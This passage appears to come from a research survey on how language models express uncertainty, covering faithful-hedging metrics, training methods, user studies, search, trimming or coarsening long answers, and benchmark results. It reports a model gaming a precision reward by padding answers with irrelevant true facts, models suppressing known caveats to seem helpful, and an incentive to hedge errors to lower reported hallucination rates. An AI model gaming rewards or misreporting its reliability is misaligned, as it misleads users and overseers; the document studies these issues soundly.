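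In the earlier example with 100 questions, a threshold of 75% withheld the 30 answers in which the model was 60% confident, 18 of them right and 12 wrong. If the model instead gives all 30 with a "probably", the user receives the 18 correct answers, and the 12 wrong ones come with a warning. Yona and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who makes clear which diagnoses are firm and which are hypotheses. Hedging in this way avoids the "utility tax" in their simulation if users can make good use of an uncertain answer.

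### What faithful uncertainty means

Yona and colleagues call a model's uncertainty faithful if the confidence its wording conveys matches its intrinsic confidence, or how consistently it gives the same answer. They measure this in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several more times. Its intrinsic confidence is the share of these answers that don't contradict the original one.
2. Have a judge model estimate how likely a reader would think the answer is, based only on the wording. This is its decisiveness.
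3. Subtract the gap between the two numbers from 1.

Suppose a model says that a birthday is 30 September, and four of ten further answers contradict it, so its intrinsic confidence is 0.6. A flat statement has a decisiveness of about 1, so it scores 0.6 for faithfulness. "It's probably 30 September" scores 0.95 if readers take it to mean the model is 65% sure. "I really don't know, but maybe 30 September" scores 0.7 if they take it to mean 30%. The measure therefore penalizes expressing too much doubt as well as too little.

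This calculation doesn't use the true birthday. Yona and colleagues argue that this makes faithful uncertainty more achievable than eliminating errors. Whether a model would give the same answer again depends only on the model, even when it can't tell whether that answer is true.

A model that is nearly always consistent could get a high average faithfulness score by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore use cMFG, a metric that averages faithfulness within each level of intrinsic confidence and weights the levels equally. They report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

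### Training a model to hedge

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to express their uncertainty more faithfully. The model first learns to put a confidence score on each sentence it writes. The reward is higher when the scores match the model's intrinsic confidence, and also includes terms for correct answers and for calibration against the facts. A second model then rewrites the reply, replacing the scores with suitable hedges. A developer can change the style of the hedges without repeating the reinforcement learning.

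The main new feature is that the model also predicts how faithful its own scores are. Training reinforces replies that are more faithful than their group's average, and does so up to twice as strongly when this prediction is accurate. Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 questions from PopQA and tested them on ten datasets, including mathematics and science questions. The table shows average accuracy and average faithfulness, with faithfulness measured by a refined version of cMFG.

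| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness / accuracy | Qwen3-8B: faithfulness / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 / 31% | 0.54 / 55% |
| Prompting | 0.67 / 28% | 0.63 / 51% |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | 0.66 / 31% | 0.67 / 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, then rewriting | 0.82 / 41% | 0.83 / 57% |

With the same kind of prompting, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70 and GPT-5 scored 0.61, so both small models became more faithful than much larger ones without losing accuracy. The self-prediction step helped Qwen most, raising the faithfulness of its numerical scores from 0.51 to 0.83. Llama's rose from 0.77 to 0.84.

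Hedges that faithfully reflect a model's confidence can still be a poor guide to whether its answers are right. After training, Llama's wording accurately conveyed its intrinsic confidence, which measures how consistent its answers were. As a probability of being right, that confidence had a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.24 it would have scored with a constant confidence of 41%, the share of answers it got right (lower scores are better). Qwen's intrinsic confidence was more useful, with a Brier score of 0.19.

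### Objections to the proposal

A model that adds "I may be wrong" to every answer makes no unqualified errors, but users can't tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. Yona and colleagues agree, and say that faithful hedges have to vary with the model's confidence in each answer. Their metric, cMFG, doesn't fully test for this. They describe 0.5 as the score for wording that is independent of confidence, and by their formula a model that always sounds certain does score 0.5. But a model that made every answer sound 50% likely would score about 0.75 if its intrinsic confidence covered the whole range from 0 to 1, which is higher than leading models typically score. Evaluators therefore also need to check whether the wording changes as confidence changes. Liu and colleagues did this by plotting the two against each other, and found that their method worked about equally well at all levels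 of confidence.

Even hedges that vary from question to question could come from a superficial rule. Yona and colleagues warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, regardless of how confident it is in the answer. They call for tests of whether the model's internal confidence causes the hedge.

The new definition could also let developers relabel errors instead of preventing them. In the example above, the 12 wrong answers stop counting as hallucinations, although they are still false. Yona and colleagues address a related concern, that their proposal might divert effort from making models more knowledgeable. They say that it complements that work, and that developers already have strong incentives to continue it. But developers would still have an incentive to lower their reported hallucination rate by adding hedges. Reporting the total number of false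 answers as well, hedged or not, would expose this.

Faithful uncertainty also leaves confident mistakes in place. If a model gives the same wrong birthday in all ten samples, its intrinsic confidence is 1, so stating the wrong date without hedging is perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues set aside these "honest mistakes". Faithful uncertainty addresses fabrications about half-known facts, but not the association-driven errors that look like knowledge inside the model.

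Finally, a hedge can weaken an assertion that the model had good grounds to make. The earlier scoring rule shows how. Suppose a flat answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, so that with no other option than abstaining, the threshold is 75%. Now suppose that a hedged answer earns 0.8 points if right and loses 0.5 if wrong. The best policy has three parts:

| Confidence | Best response |
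|---|---|
| Below 38% | Abstain |
| 38% to 93% | Hedge |
| Above 93% | State the answer flatly |

Hedging lets the model give answers it would otherwise have withheld, those with confidence between 38% and 75%. But it also replaces flat statements with hedged ones when confidence is between 75% and 93%. This is an improvement if the assumed points are right. If readers ignore hedged answers, a hedged correct answer is worth much less than 0.8 points, and the model should hedge less often. Adding a third option therefore doesn't remove the trade-off, as Yona and colleagues suggest, but it makes mistakes in setting the threshold less harmful.

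They rely mainly on faithfulness to prevent excessive hedging, since it penalizes unnecessary hedges. They also recommend attaching the hedge to the uncertain detail, such as a single date or line of code, so that it doesn't weaken the rest of the reply. Ideally, the hedge should also give the reason for the doubt, so that the user knows whether to clarify the question ("It depends on what you meant") or look elsewhere ("I don't recall").

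### When the request suppresses the hedge

Models don't always express doubts they can identify. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six descriptions of companies that had adopted AI. In one, the time employees took to write reports fell by 40%, but the company had changed its workflow at the same time. None of the descriptions contained enough evidence to show that AI had caused the improvement. Okumura requested an academic examination of the causal relationship in one version of each prompt, and management advice that the user could present at a meeting in the other.

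Okumura counted a reply as cautious if it named a specific problem with the causal claim, such as another possible cause. Each figure below covers 60 replies.

| Model | Academic prompt | Practical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% |

Of the 35 cautious replies to practical prompts, 34 came from one scenario, where the user asked how to judge the evidence. In the other five scenarios, the user asked for help with a proposal or an explanation, and only one of 200 replies was cautious. When Okumura then asked the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, 73% to 100% of their replies were cautious.

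The models could therefore identify the gaps in the evidence, but rarely mentioned them unprompted to someone who wanted a recommendation. Okumura suggests that a tendency to be helpful suppresses caution, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The contrast also partly reflects the instructions, because the academic prompt and the follow-up both explicitly asked about causality. All the prompts were in Japanese and were about AI adoption. Claude Opus 4.7 was both one of the models tested and the judge, although its ratings matched Okumura's on 90% of a sample of 50 replies.

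This failure differs from inventing a birthday because the evidence is in the prompt. But it shows that how a model hedges on neutrally worded quiz questions may be a poor guide to how it hedges when giving advice.

### How readers respond to refusals and hedges

Whether hedging is better than abstaining also depends on the readers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 US adults 18 questions with replies from an AI system. Depending on the group, the system refused to answer none, two or four of them. Half of the remaining replies were correct and half were false. Some groups received a short reason for each refusal, such as a lack of relevant information.

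Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals. They rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones. Unexplained refusals scored only about 1.2 for satisfaction. Giving a reason raised this to 1.9 when there were two refusals, but made no statistically significant difference when there were four.

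Nahar and colleagues found that participants rated a system's answers no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did. The participants were right, because the researchers had assigned refusals to questions in rotation, so the refusing systems gave false answers just as often when they did answer. The study therefore can't show how people would respond over time to a system whose refusals prevented errors. Participants also had nothing at stake and rated replies to questions they hadn't asked.

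The experiment didn't include hedged answers. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested them in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the system used first-person hedges like the one in the title, participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were also more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

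This supports the claim that a hedged error does less harm than a confident one. It also shows that wording matters, even between hedges that seem to express similar doubt. The benefit depends on which answers are hedged, because a reader who trusts a hedged answer less will also be slower to accept it when it is correct.

### Preference for confident wording

Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. If people prefer confident replies, this training can teach a model not to express uncertainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people's judgements in such datasets were biased against text that expressed uncertainty. Yona and colleagues cite evidence that models become considerably more overconfident during this stage of training. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that training a model for user satisfaction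 would similarly favour a false answer over a refusal.

Yona and colleagues acknowledge that users may prefer decisive answers, but reply that their proposal concerns factual questions, not creative work, and that hedges on specific details need not be disruptive. Neither point shows that people would choose a hedged reply over a decisive one in a side-by-side comparison. Liu and colleagues found that people strongly preferred their varied hedges to the repetitive ones of an earlier method, with win rates of at least 95% for naturalness and helpfulness. But both replies contained hedges, so the result doesn't show a preference for hedging over confidence.

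According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats in response to user feedback. The update also reduced "overly declarative phrasing", so users had apparently complained about misplaced confidence too.

### What developers ask of an uncertain model

The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, ranked the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain (OpenAI, 2024). From best to worst, they were a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking implies that a model should sometimes abstain even when it could hedge, because a hedged wrong answer is worse than no answer. OpenAI didn't specify how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so the ranking can't determine how confident a model should be before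 it hedges or answers confidently.

In the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the instruction to express uncertainty had relatively low authority. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists this instruction as a guideline, while the rules against lying and factual errors are user-level defaults. OpenAI (2025) explains that users can override those defaults only with explicit instructions, but that context alone can override a guideline. A request for a persuasive presentation might therefore justify leaving out hedges. Okumura's results fit this pattern, but Anthropic's and Google's models behaved the same way, so OpenAI's rule can't be the general cause.

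Later versions still made the model responsible for expressing uncertainty. The October 2025 version listed this as one way to reduce the impact of errors (OpenAI, 2025). An August 2026 update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. The company asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and lists needless caveats among the failures of an over-cautious model. Both companies therefore recognize that a model can express too much or too little confidence, but they leave the model to judge how much doubt a particular user needs to hear.

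### Searching instead of abstaining

A model that can search can look up a birthday it doesn't know. If it finds a reliable source, it can make a warranted assertion instead of hedging or abstaining. Yona and colleagues argue that the model still needs to recognize its own uncertainty, both to decide when to search and to judge whether to trust the results over its own memory. But a model that underestimates its knowledge can search unnecessarily instead of hedging or abstaining, which wastes time and computation but still gives the user an answer.

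Search can't help with every question. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some of the unanswerable questions concerned the future, some had false premises ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") and some lacked necessary context ("What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state). The models could search Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

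One small model, Hermes 3 3B, strongly affected the averages, so the table also gives them without it.

| Models | Search | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | No | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| All nine | Yes | 68.8% | 47.7% |
| Without Hermes 3 3B | No | 58.0% | 52.7% |
| Without Hermes 3 3B | Yes | 70.7% | 50.2% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that search improves answers but harms abstention. The improvement in answers is large and appears in every model. The harm to abstention is mostly due to Hermes, and the average fall for the other eight models is only 2.5 percentage points. Even without search, the models answered nearly half of the unanswerable questions. They did worst on questions with missing context, declining only 28% of them without search and 22% with it.

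When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped after the first search and peaked at about seven. Its rate of correct abstention kept falling, while its computation per correct response kept rising. On average, the models used 3.6 times as much computation per correct response when they searched a noisy collection of web pages instead of Wikipedia. They abstained more reliably when the search results contained evidence against an answer.

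The models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may search more selectively. When a fact is written down somewhere, search can reduce fabrication and over-abstention at the same time, which no threshold can do. If a question has a false premise or lacks context, the model has to correct the premise or ask what the user meant, and more search results may only make a fabricated answer look better supported.

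## Long answers with fewer or less specific claims

A model asked for a biography can leave out the person's birthday or give only the year. Either change makes the biography less likely to contain an error, and the reader sees no refusal. If the model were asked for the birthday directly, it would have to say that it won't give one.

### One biography in three versions

Suppose a model writes a short biography of Ada Marsh, an imaginary botanist born in Bristol on 9 May 1907. The model is sure of her occupation and her book, but less than 75% confident in each of its other claims. One developer deletes every claim below 75%, and another replaces each with a vaguer claim that the model is at least 75% confident in.

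| | Full | Trimmed | Coarser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | botanist | botanist | botanist |
| Birthplace | London (wrong) | – | England |
| Birth date | 4 May 1907 (wrong) | – | 1907 |
| Employer | Kew Gardens | – | a botanical garden |
| Book | a guide to mosses | a guide to mosses | a guide to mosses |
| Correct claims | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Wrong claims | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Information lost | – | 63% | 24% |

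The last row uses a measure from *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026). If a claim fits n of the N people in a database, its information score is 1 − log n / log N. The database Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore scores 0.39 and "born in England" 0.28, while a claim that fits everyone scores 0.

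The table uses a hypothetical database of 10 million people, of whom 100,000 were botanists. In the database, 100,000 people were born in England, including 10,000 in London, and 36,500 were born in 1907, including 100 on 4 May. It also has 10,000 people who worked at a botanical garden, including 1,000 at Kew, and 100 people who wrote a guide to mosses.

Trimming removes both errors, but also the correct claim about Kew and all information about Marsh's birth. The coarser version keeps about twice as much information as the trimmed one. It also contains more correct information than the full version (2.06 against 1.57), because two wrong claims become correct when made less specific. If the model's confidence in Kew was 70%, the 75% standard did not warrant naming Kew flatly, but it did warrant saying "a botanical garden".

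### Precision, recall and F1@K

Claim-level precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. In practice, it is S/T, where a checker finds supporting evidence for S of the answer's T claims. Recall should measure how much of the relevant information the answer contains, but a complete list of that information rarely exists. LongFact, a 2024 set of questions that call for long answers, instead sets a desirable number of claims, K. Recall is then S/K, capped at 1, and F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

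With K set to 5, the three biographies score as follows:

| | Full | Trimmed | Coarser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Recall | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| F1@5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

The trimmed and coarser versions have the same precision, and so would the single sentence "Ada Marsh was a botanist." As with accuracy on attempted questions, a model is most likely to get a perfect score by making only its safest claim.

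In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. One method, FAITH, cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision of the five, 37% compared with the original model's 35%, but recall at K = 20 fell from the original model's 47% to 2%. *HalluLens* (2025) reports a milder case. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5%, compared with the highest score of 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

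F1@K has the same loophole as SimpleQA's F1. Until an answer has K supported claims, adding a guess can raise the score on average even if the guess is probably wrong. The full biography, which scores 0.60, would gain on average from any claim more than 30% likely to be right. Once an answer has K supported claims, recall can't rise, so only claims that improve precision help. The score therefore depends heavily on K, and at K = 2 the trimmed biography would get a perfect score.

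F1@K also gives "England" the same credit as "London". It can detect that a model says less, but not that it has become vaguer.

### Removing claims to meet a target

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, trim answers in a way that guarantees a chosen level of accuracy. Their main version has five steps:

1. GPT-4 answers a question and splits its answer into short claims.
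2. GPT-4 writes five more answers. Each claim's score is the number of these that also contain it.
3. People check the claims for a set of calibration questions. For each question, the developer finds the lowest threshold at which no wrong claims remain, there or at any stricter threshold.
4. The developer sorts these thresholds and picks one high enough for the target. With 49 calibration questions and a target of 80%, this is the 40th lowest.
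5. For a new question, the system removes the claims that score below the threshold, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a new text.

The trimmed answer then has at least an 80% chance of containing no wrong claims, subject to the same caveats as conformal abstention. In particular, an empty answer counts as correct.

| Questions | Answers without a wrong claim, before → after | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|
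| Biographies | about 25% → 80% | about half |
| Natural Questions | about 78% → 93% | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 75% → 90% | about a tenth |

Biographies lose so much partly because one wrong claim makes the whole answer count as wrong. If an answer has 16 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all 16 are right only 44% of the time. Cutting the answer to eight claims raises this to 66%, even if the removed claims were as reliable as the rest.

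The trimming removed correct claims too. Most biographies lost about half of their claims, although about a quarter of the biographies had contained no errors, so the number of correct claims lost was probably large. These figures come from only 50 questions per set and a 2023 model, and a stronger model should need less trimming.

The loss is also hard to notice in the trimmed texts. GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy originally gave a date and place of birth and mentioned three award nominations. The trimmed version omits these details but still reads like a complete short biography, covering his newspaper work, books and teaching.

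### Making claims vaguer

Deleting a claim removes any correct parts along with the errors. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* proposes a method called DRAG that instead adjusts how specific an answer is. DRAG samples several answers and returns the most specific answer consistent with them. If the samples for Barack Obama's birth date name different days in 1961, DRAG can answer "1961", which the paper's GRANOLA scoring accepts as well as "August 4, 1961". Accuracy rose by nearly 20 percentage points on average, and by more for rare subjects.

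A model can achieve a gain like this just by being vaguer, so *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* uses a score that gives less credit for vaguer answers. A correct full date earns 1 point, a correct year earns 0.54, an abstention earns 0, and any wrong answer loses 1. Under this score, a model that is certain of the year should give the full date only if that date is more than 77% likely to be right.

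The paper then trains models to choose the level of detail themselves. It samples 20 answers to each question about a famous person's dates or places of birth and death. The training target is the most specific value on which at least 16 agree, or "I don't know" if there is none. On dates, this raised the average score of Ministral 3 3B from −0.24 to 0.30. Shortening all its dates to the year would have raised the score only to 0.15, so the model had learned something about when to be vague.

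The larger Gemma 4 31B did better with the simple rule (0.30) than after training (0.16). On other kinds of question, training made Gemma more accurate but replaced many appropriate abstentions with errors. In 916 of the 1,103 comparisons where a judge preferred the original model's answer, the original had abstained and the trained model had answered wrongly. Encouraging vaguer answers can therefore bring back fabrications that abstention had prevented.

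In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) make answers vague enough to guarantee a target accuracy. They draw 100 answers from Llama 3 8B and group those that mean the same thing. Starting from the most common answer, they add the alternatives closest to it in meaning. If a model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, they add 2019 first. GPT-4o then writes a statement that fits the answers included so far but not the others. They use calibration questions to determine how many of the 100 answers the statement must cover to reach the target accuracy.

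Accuracy on new questions from SimpleQA and Natural Questions stayed within the guaranteed range. These figures aren't comparable with ordinary SimpleQA scores, because the grader accepted correct answers that were less specific than the reference.

Jiang and colleagues also trained a model to rewrite single claims to suit a requested level of confidence. In their examples, it left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every level. It changed "Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994" to "born in the year 1994" at a middle level, and to born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate" at a higher one. The last version is hard to get wrong but tells the reader almost nothing, so an accuracy target needs a separate measure of how informative the claims are.

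Goren and colleagues use such a measure to compare making claims vaguer with deleting them. For each claim below the confidence threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions and rates its confidence in each. The system keeps the most specific version that clears the threshold, and deletes the claim if none does. Across five models, the researchers plotted the share of wrong claims against the share of information kept. The area under this curve was 21% smaller with vaguer claims than with deletion for biographies, and 13% smaller for LongFact. For GPT-5.2's biographies, it was 36% smaller.

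Making claims vaguer generally left fewer errors than deleting them when both methods kept the same amount of information. This improves the trade-off between errors and information, whereas a stricter threshold reduces errors only by losing more information. But the method relies on the model's stated confidence, so a false claim to which the model assigns high confidence keeps all its detail.

### Rewards for long answers

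Reinforcement learning can change which claims a model writes in the first place. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before writing long answers. Their reward is

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × preferred

where F is the number of supported claims and T the total. "Preferred" is 1 if a judge model likes the answer better than the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. The table shows averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

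| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise of ten answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Precision term only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

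Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding precision alone can teach a model to write much shorter answers. Consistent with this, fine-tuning on the most precise answers reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. But reinforcement learning with only the precision term increased that number, perhaps partly because the term divides supported claims by total claims plus one. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.5 and an answer with 50 scores 0.98, so the term already favours longer answers.

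The model instead exploited the reward by making irrelevant claims. Asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes in an early experiment, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term made this worse, and the win rate fell to 36.9%. Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50%.

Chen and colleagues' main model uses only precision and relevance. On average, its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while its supported claims rose by 23%. These figures don't show whether it dropped particular claims that the original model had good grounds for. Automatic judges produced all the scores.

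Amatya and colleagues independently tried to reproduce the result, but their attempt was inconclusive. With about a tenth of the training steps, they raised precision on biographies by only one point, and supported claims fell slightly. They also found correct but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies from methods that gave long answers. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered these methods' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on other instructions.

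A stricter reward shortens answers. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model 1 point if every factual sentence in its answer had support and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a reward based on how many of a question's key points the answer covered, as a share of a checklist written by other models. A combined reward weighted support at 50%, the checklist at 40% and a judge's preference at 10%.

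| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, original | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Support only | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
| Checklist only | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Combined | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

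Rewarding support alone more than halved both the number of claims the DeepSeek model made and its checklist score. In early runs the model's answers shrank so quickly that the researchers added a penalty for very short ones. Qwen's win rate in creative writing against a fixed competitor also fell, from 21% to 11%.

Rewarding the checklist alone had the opposite effect, producing long answers that were rarely free of unsupported claims. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Eat Your Precision* and added a term that requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct. Answers became shorter but covered about as much of the checklist. On one set of medical questions, the win rate against the original model rose from 11% to 68%.

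In Wang and colleagues' study, the combined reward raised both models' average support and checklist scores. The DeepSeek model made slightly fewer claims, so its selection of claims must have improved. But these averages include two tests that supplied a source text. When Qwen wrote biographies from memory, about 10% of its answers were fully supported before training, and fewer than 1% were after training with any of the rewards. A better reward can teach a model which claims to include, but it doesn't supply facts the model never learned.

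## What released models show

Most of the experiments described so far used small open models, and developers say little about how they train their largest ones. But outside testers can count how often each released model answers correctly, answers wrongly or abstains. Comparing these counts between successive versions of a model gives a rough idea of how fabrication and warranted answers changed.

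### AA-Omniscience and its revision

AA-Omniscience has the largest collection of such counts. An AI agent writes its questions from authoritative sources, and people review them. The questions cover subjects that matter to industries and academic fields, not trivia, and models answer them from memory. Jackson and colleagues argue that remembered knowledge is useful even to a model that can search, because the model needs it to choose the right search terms. For example, a model asked about MCP in software should search for "Model Context Protocol", not an invented phrase such as "Multi Client Persistence".

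In October 2026 the company behind the test released version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published, along with questions so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so old and new scores aren't directly comparable.

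Published figures for the same model changed over time, even on the old version. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* put Fable 5's hallucination rate at 55% when the model was released in June 2026, but by September the figure was 64%. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page listed Claude 4.1 Opus at 0%. This was probably because of missing data, since the model's rate was 48% when the test launched. Comparisons are therefore safest between figures published at the same time.

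### The latest results

In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on version 1.1, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The gap between the two means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon as having the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Carbon's figures are harder to work out, but its net score was at most 64, because Fable 5.2 took the top three places at different effort settings with 67, 65 and 64. Carbon gave so few wrong answers that its accuracy was at most about 66%.

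| Model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | at most 66% | 1–4% | at least a third | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate about 14 times Carbon's, although it answered only 12 questions in 100 incorrectly. The rate is calculated only over the questions a model didn't get right, which for Fable 5.2 were 21 in 100. As a model learns more, this group shrinks and hard questions make up more of it, so the rate can stay high while errors become rare.

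Fable 5.2 gave at least 13 more correct answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and roughly 8 to 11 more wrong ones. Carbon would score higher only if the penalty per wrong answer was more than about 1.2 points, and the penalty would have to be larger still if Carbon's accuracy was well below 66%. Carbon didn't fully answer at least a third of the questions, and these figures don't show whether it lacked the answers or withheld ones it had good grounds for.

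The company's overall Intelligence Index can even give a very accurate model a higher score for withholding a correct answer. In the index, accuracy has a weight of 10%, and one minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. If Fable 5.2 had correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, its accuracy would have risen from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also have risen, from 12 out of 21 (57%) to 12 out of 20 (60%). The combined contribution of these two measures to its index score would have fallen from 10.04 points to 10.00.

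### Models that made fewer errors by knowing more

When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8 and a hallucination rate of 48%. These figures imply that it answered about 36% of all questions correctly and 31% incorrectly. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the top net score, which Jackson and colleagues give as 44, and Claude Fable 5.1 was within a point of it. Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly and 24% incorrectly. It made fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus, but its hallucination rate was much higher, at 73%.

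Successive models from the same developer show similar changes. The shares in the table are calculated from published accuracy and hallucination rates, which come from the March 2026 results page for Gemini and Sonnet and from Artificial Analysis (2026) for Fable.

| Earlier → later model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 39% → 56% | 53% → 40% | 8% → 4% | 87% → 91% |
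| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 32% → 40% | 32% → 28% | 36% → 32% | 47% → 46% |
| Claude Fable 5 → 5.1 | 65.4% → 67.2% | 22.0% → 23.8% | 12.6% → 9.0% | 64% → 73% |

Gemini 3 Pro abstained less than its predecessor but made a quarter fewer errors. Google DeepMind (2025) reported a 35% lower error rate on FACTS Parametric, its own test of recall. Gemini 3 Pro would seem slightly worse than its predecessor if judged by the hallucination rate alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones, so neither developer had to suppress correct answers overall to reduce errors. These models probably stored more facts or retrieved them more reliably.

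From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, by contrast, correct and wrong answers each rose by 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 would score 3.6 points lower than Fable 5.

The step from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was more clearly an improvement. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%, as the model answered more often when uncertain. But its net score rose by 7 points, so correct answers increased more than errors.

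### Models that made fewer errors by abstaining more

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is the closest thing to a natural experiment on abstention. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reported that the hallucination rate fell from 88% to 50% while accuracy stayed about the same. The March results page gives slightly different figures, including a 91% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. The table uses the March figures for this pair and for three other pairs in which accuracy fell.

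| Earlier → later model | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered or partly correct | Errors removed per correct answer lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 55.9% → 55.3% | 40.1% → 22.3% | 4.0% → 22.4% | 27 |
| GLM-4.7 → GLM-5 | 29.3% → 26.9% | 63.9% → 24.9% | 6.9% → 48.3% | 16 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash → February 2026 update | 24.9% → 20.2% | 68.4% → 38.6% | 6.7% → 41.2% | 6 |
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 40.7% → 37.6% | 48.7% → 32.0% | 10.6% → 30.4% | 5 |

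All four developers cut far more errors than correct answers. If Gemini 3 Pro had reached its successor's coverage by withholding answers at random, it would have lost about 11 points of accuracy instead of less than one. For GPT-5, the loss would have been 9 points instead of 3. Even for GPT-5.1, a penalty of about a fifth of a point per error would be enough to justify the change.

The updated MiMo model gave about a fifth fewer correct answers than the original, which matters to people who needed those answers. The totals don't show how many of the lost answers were lucky guesses.

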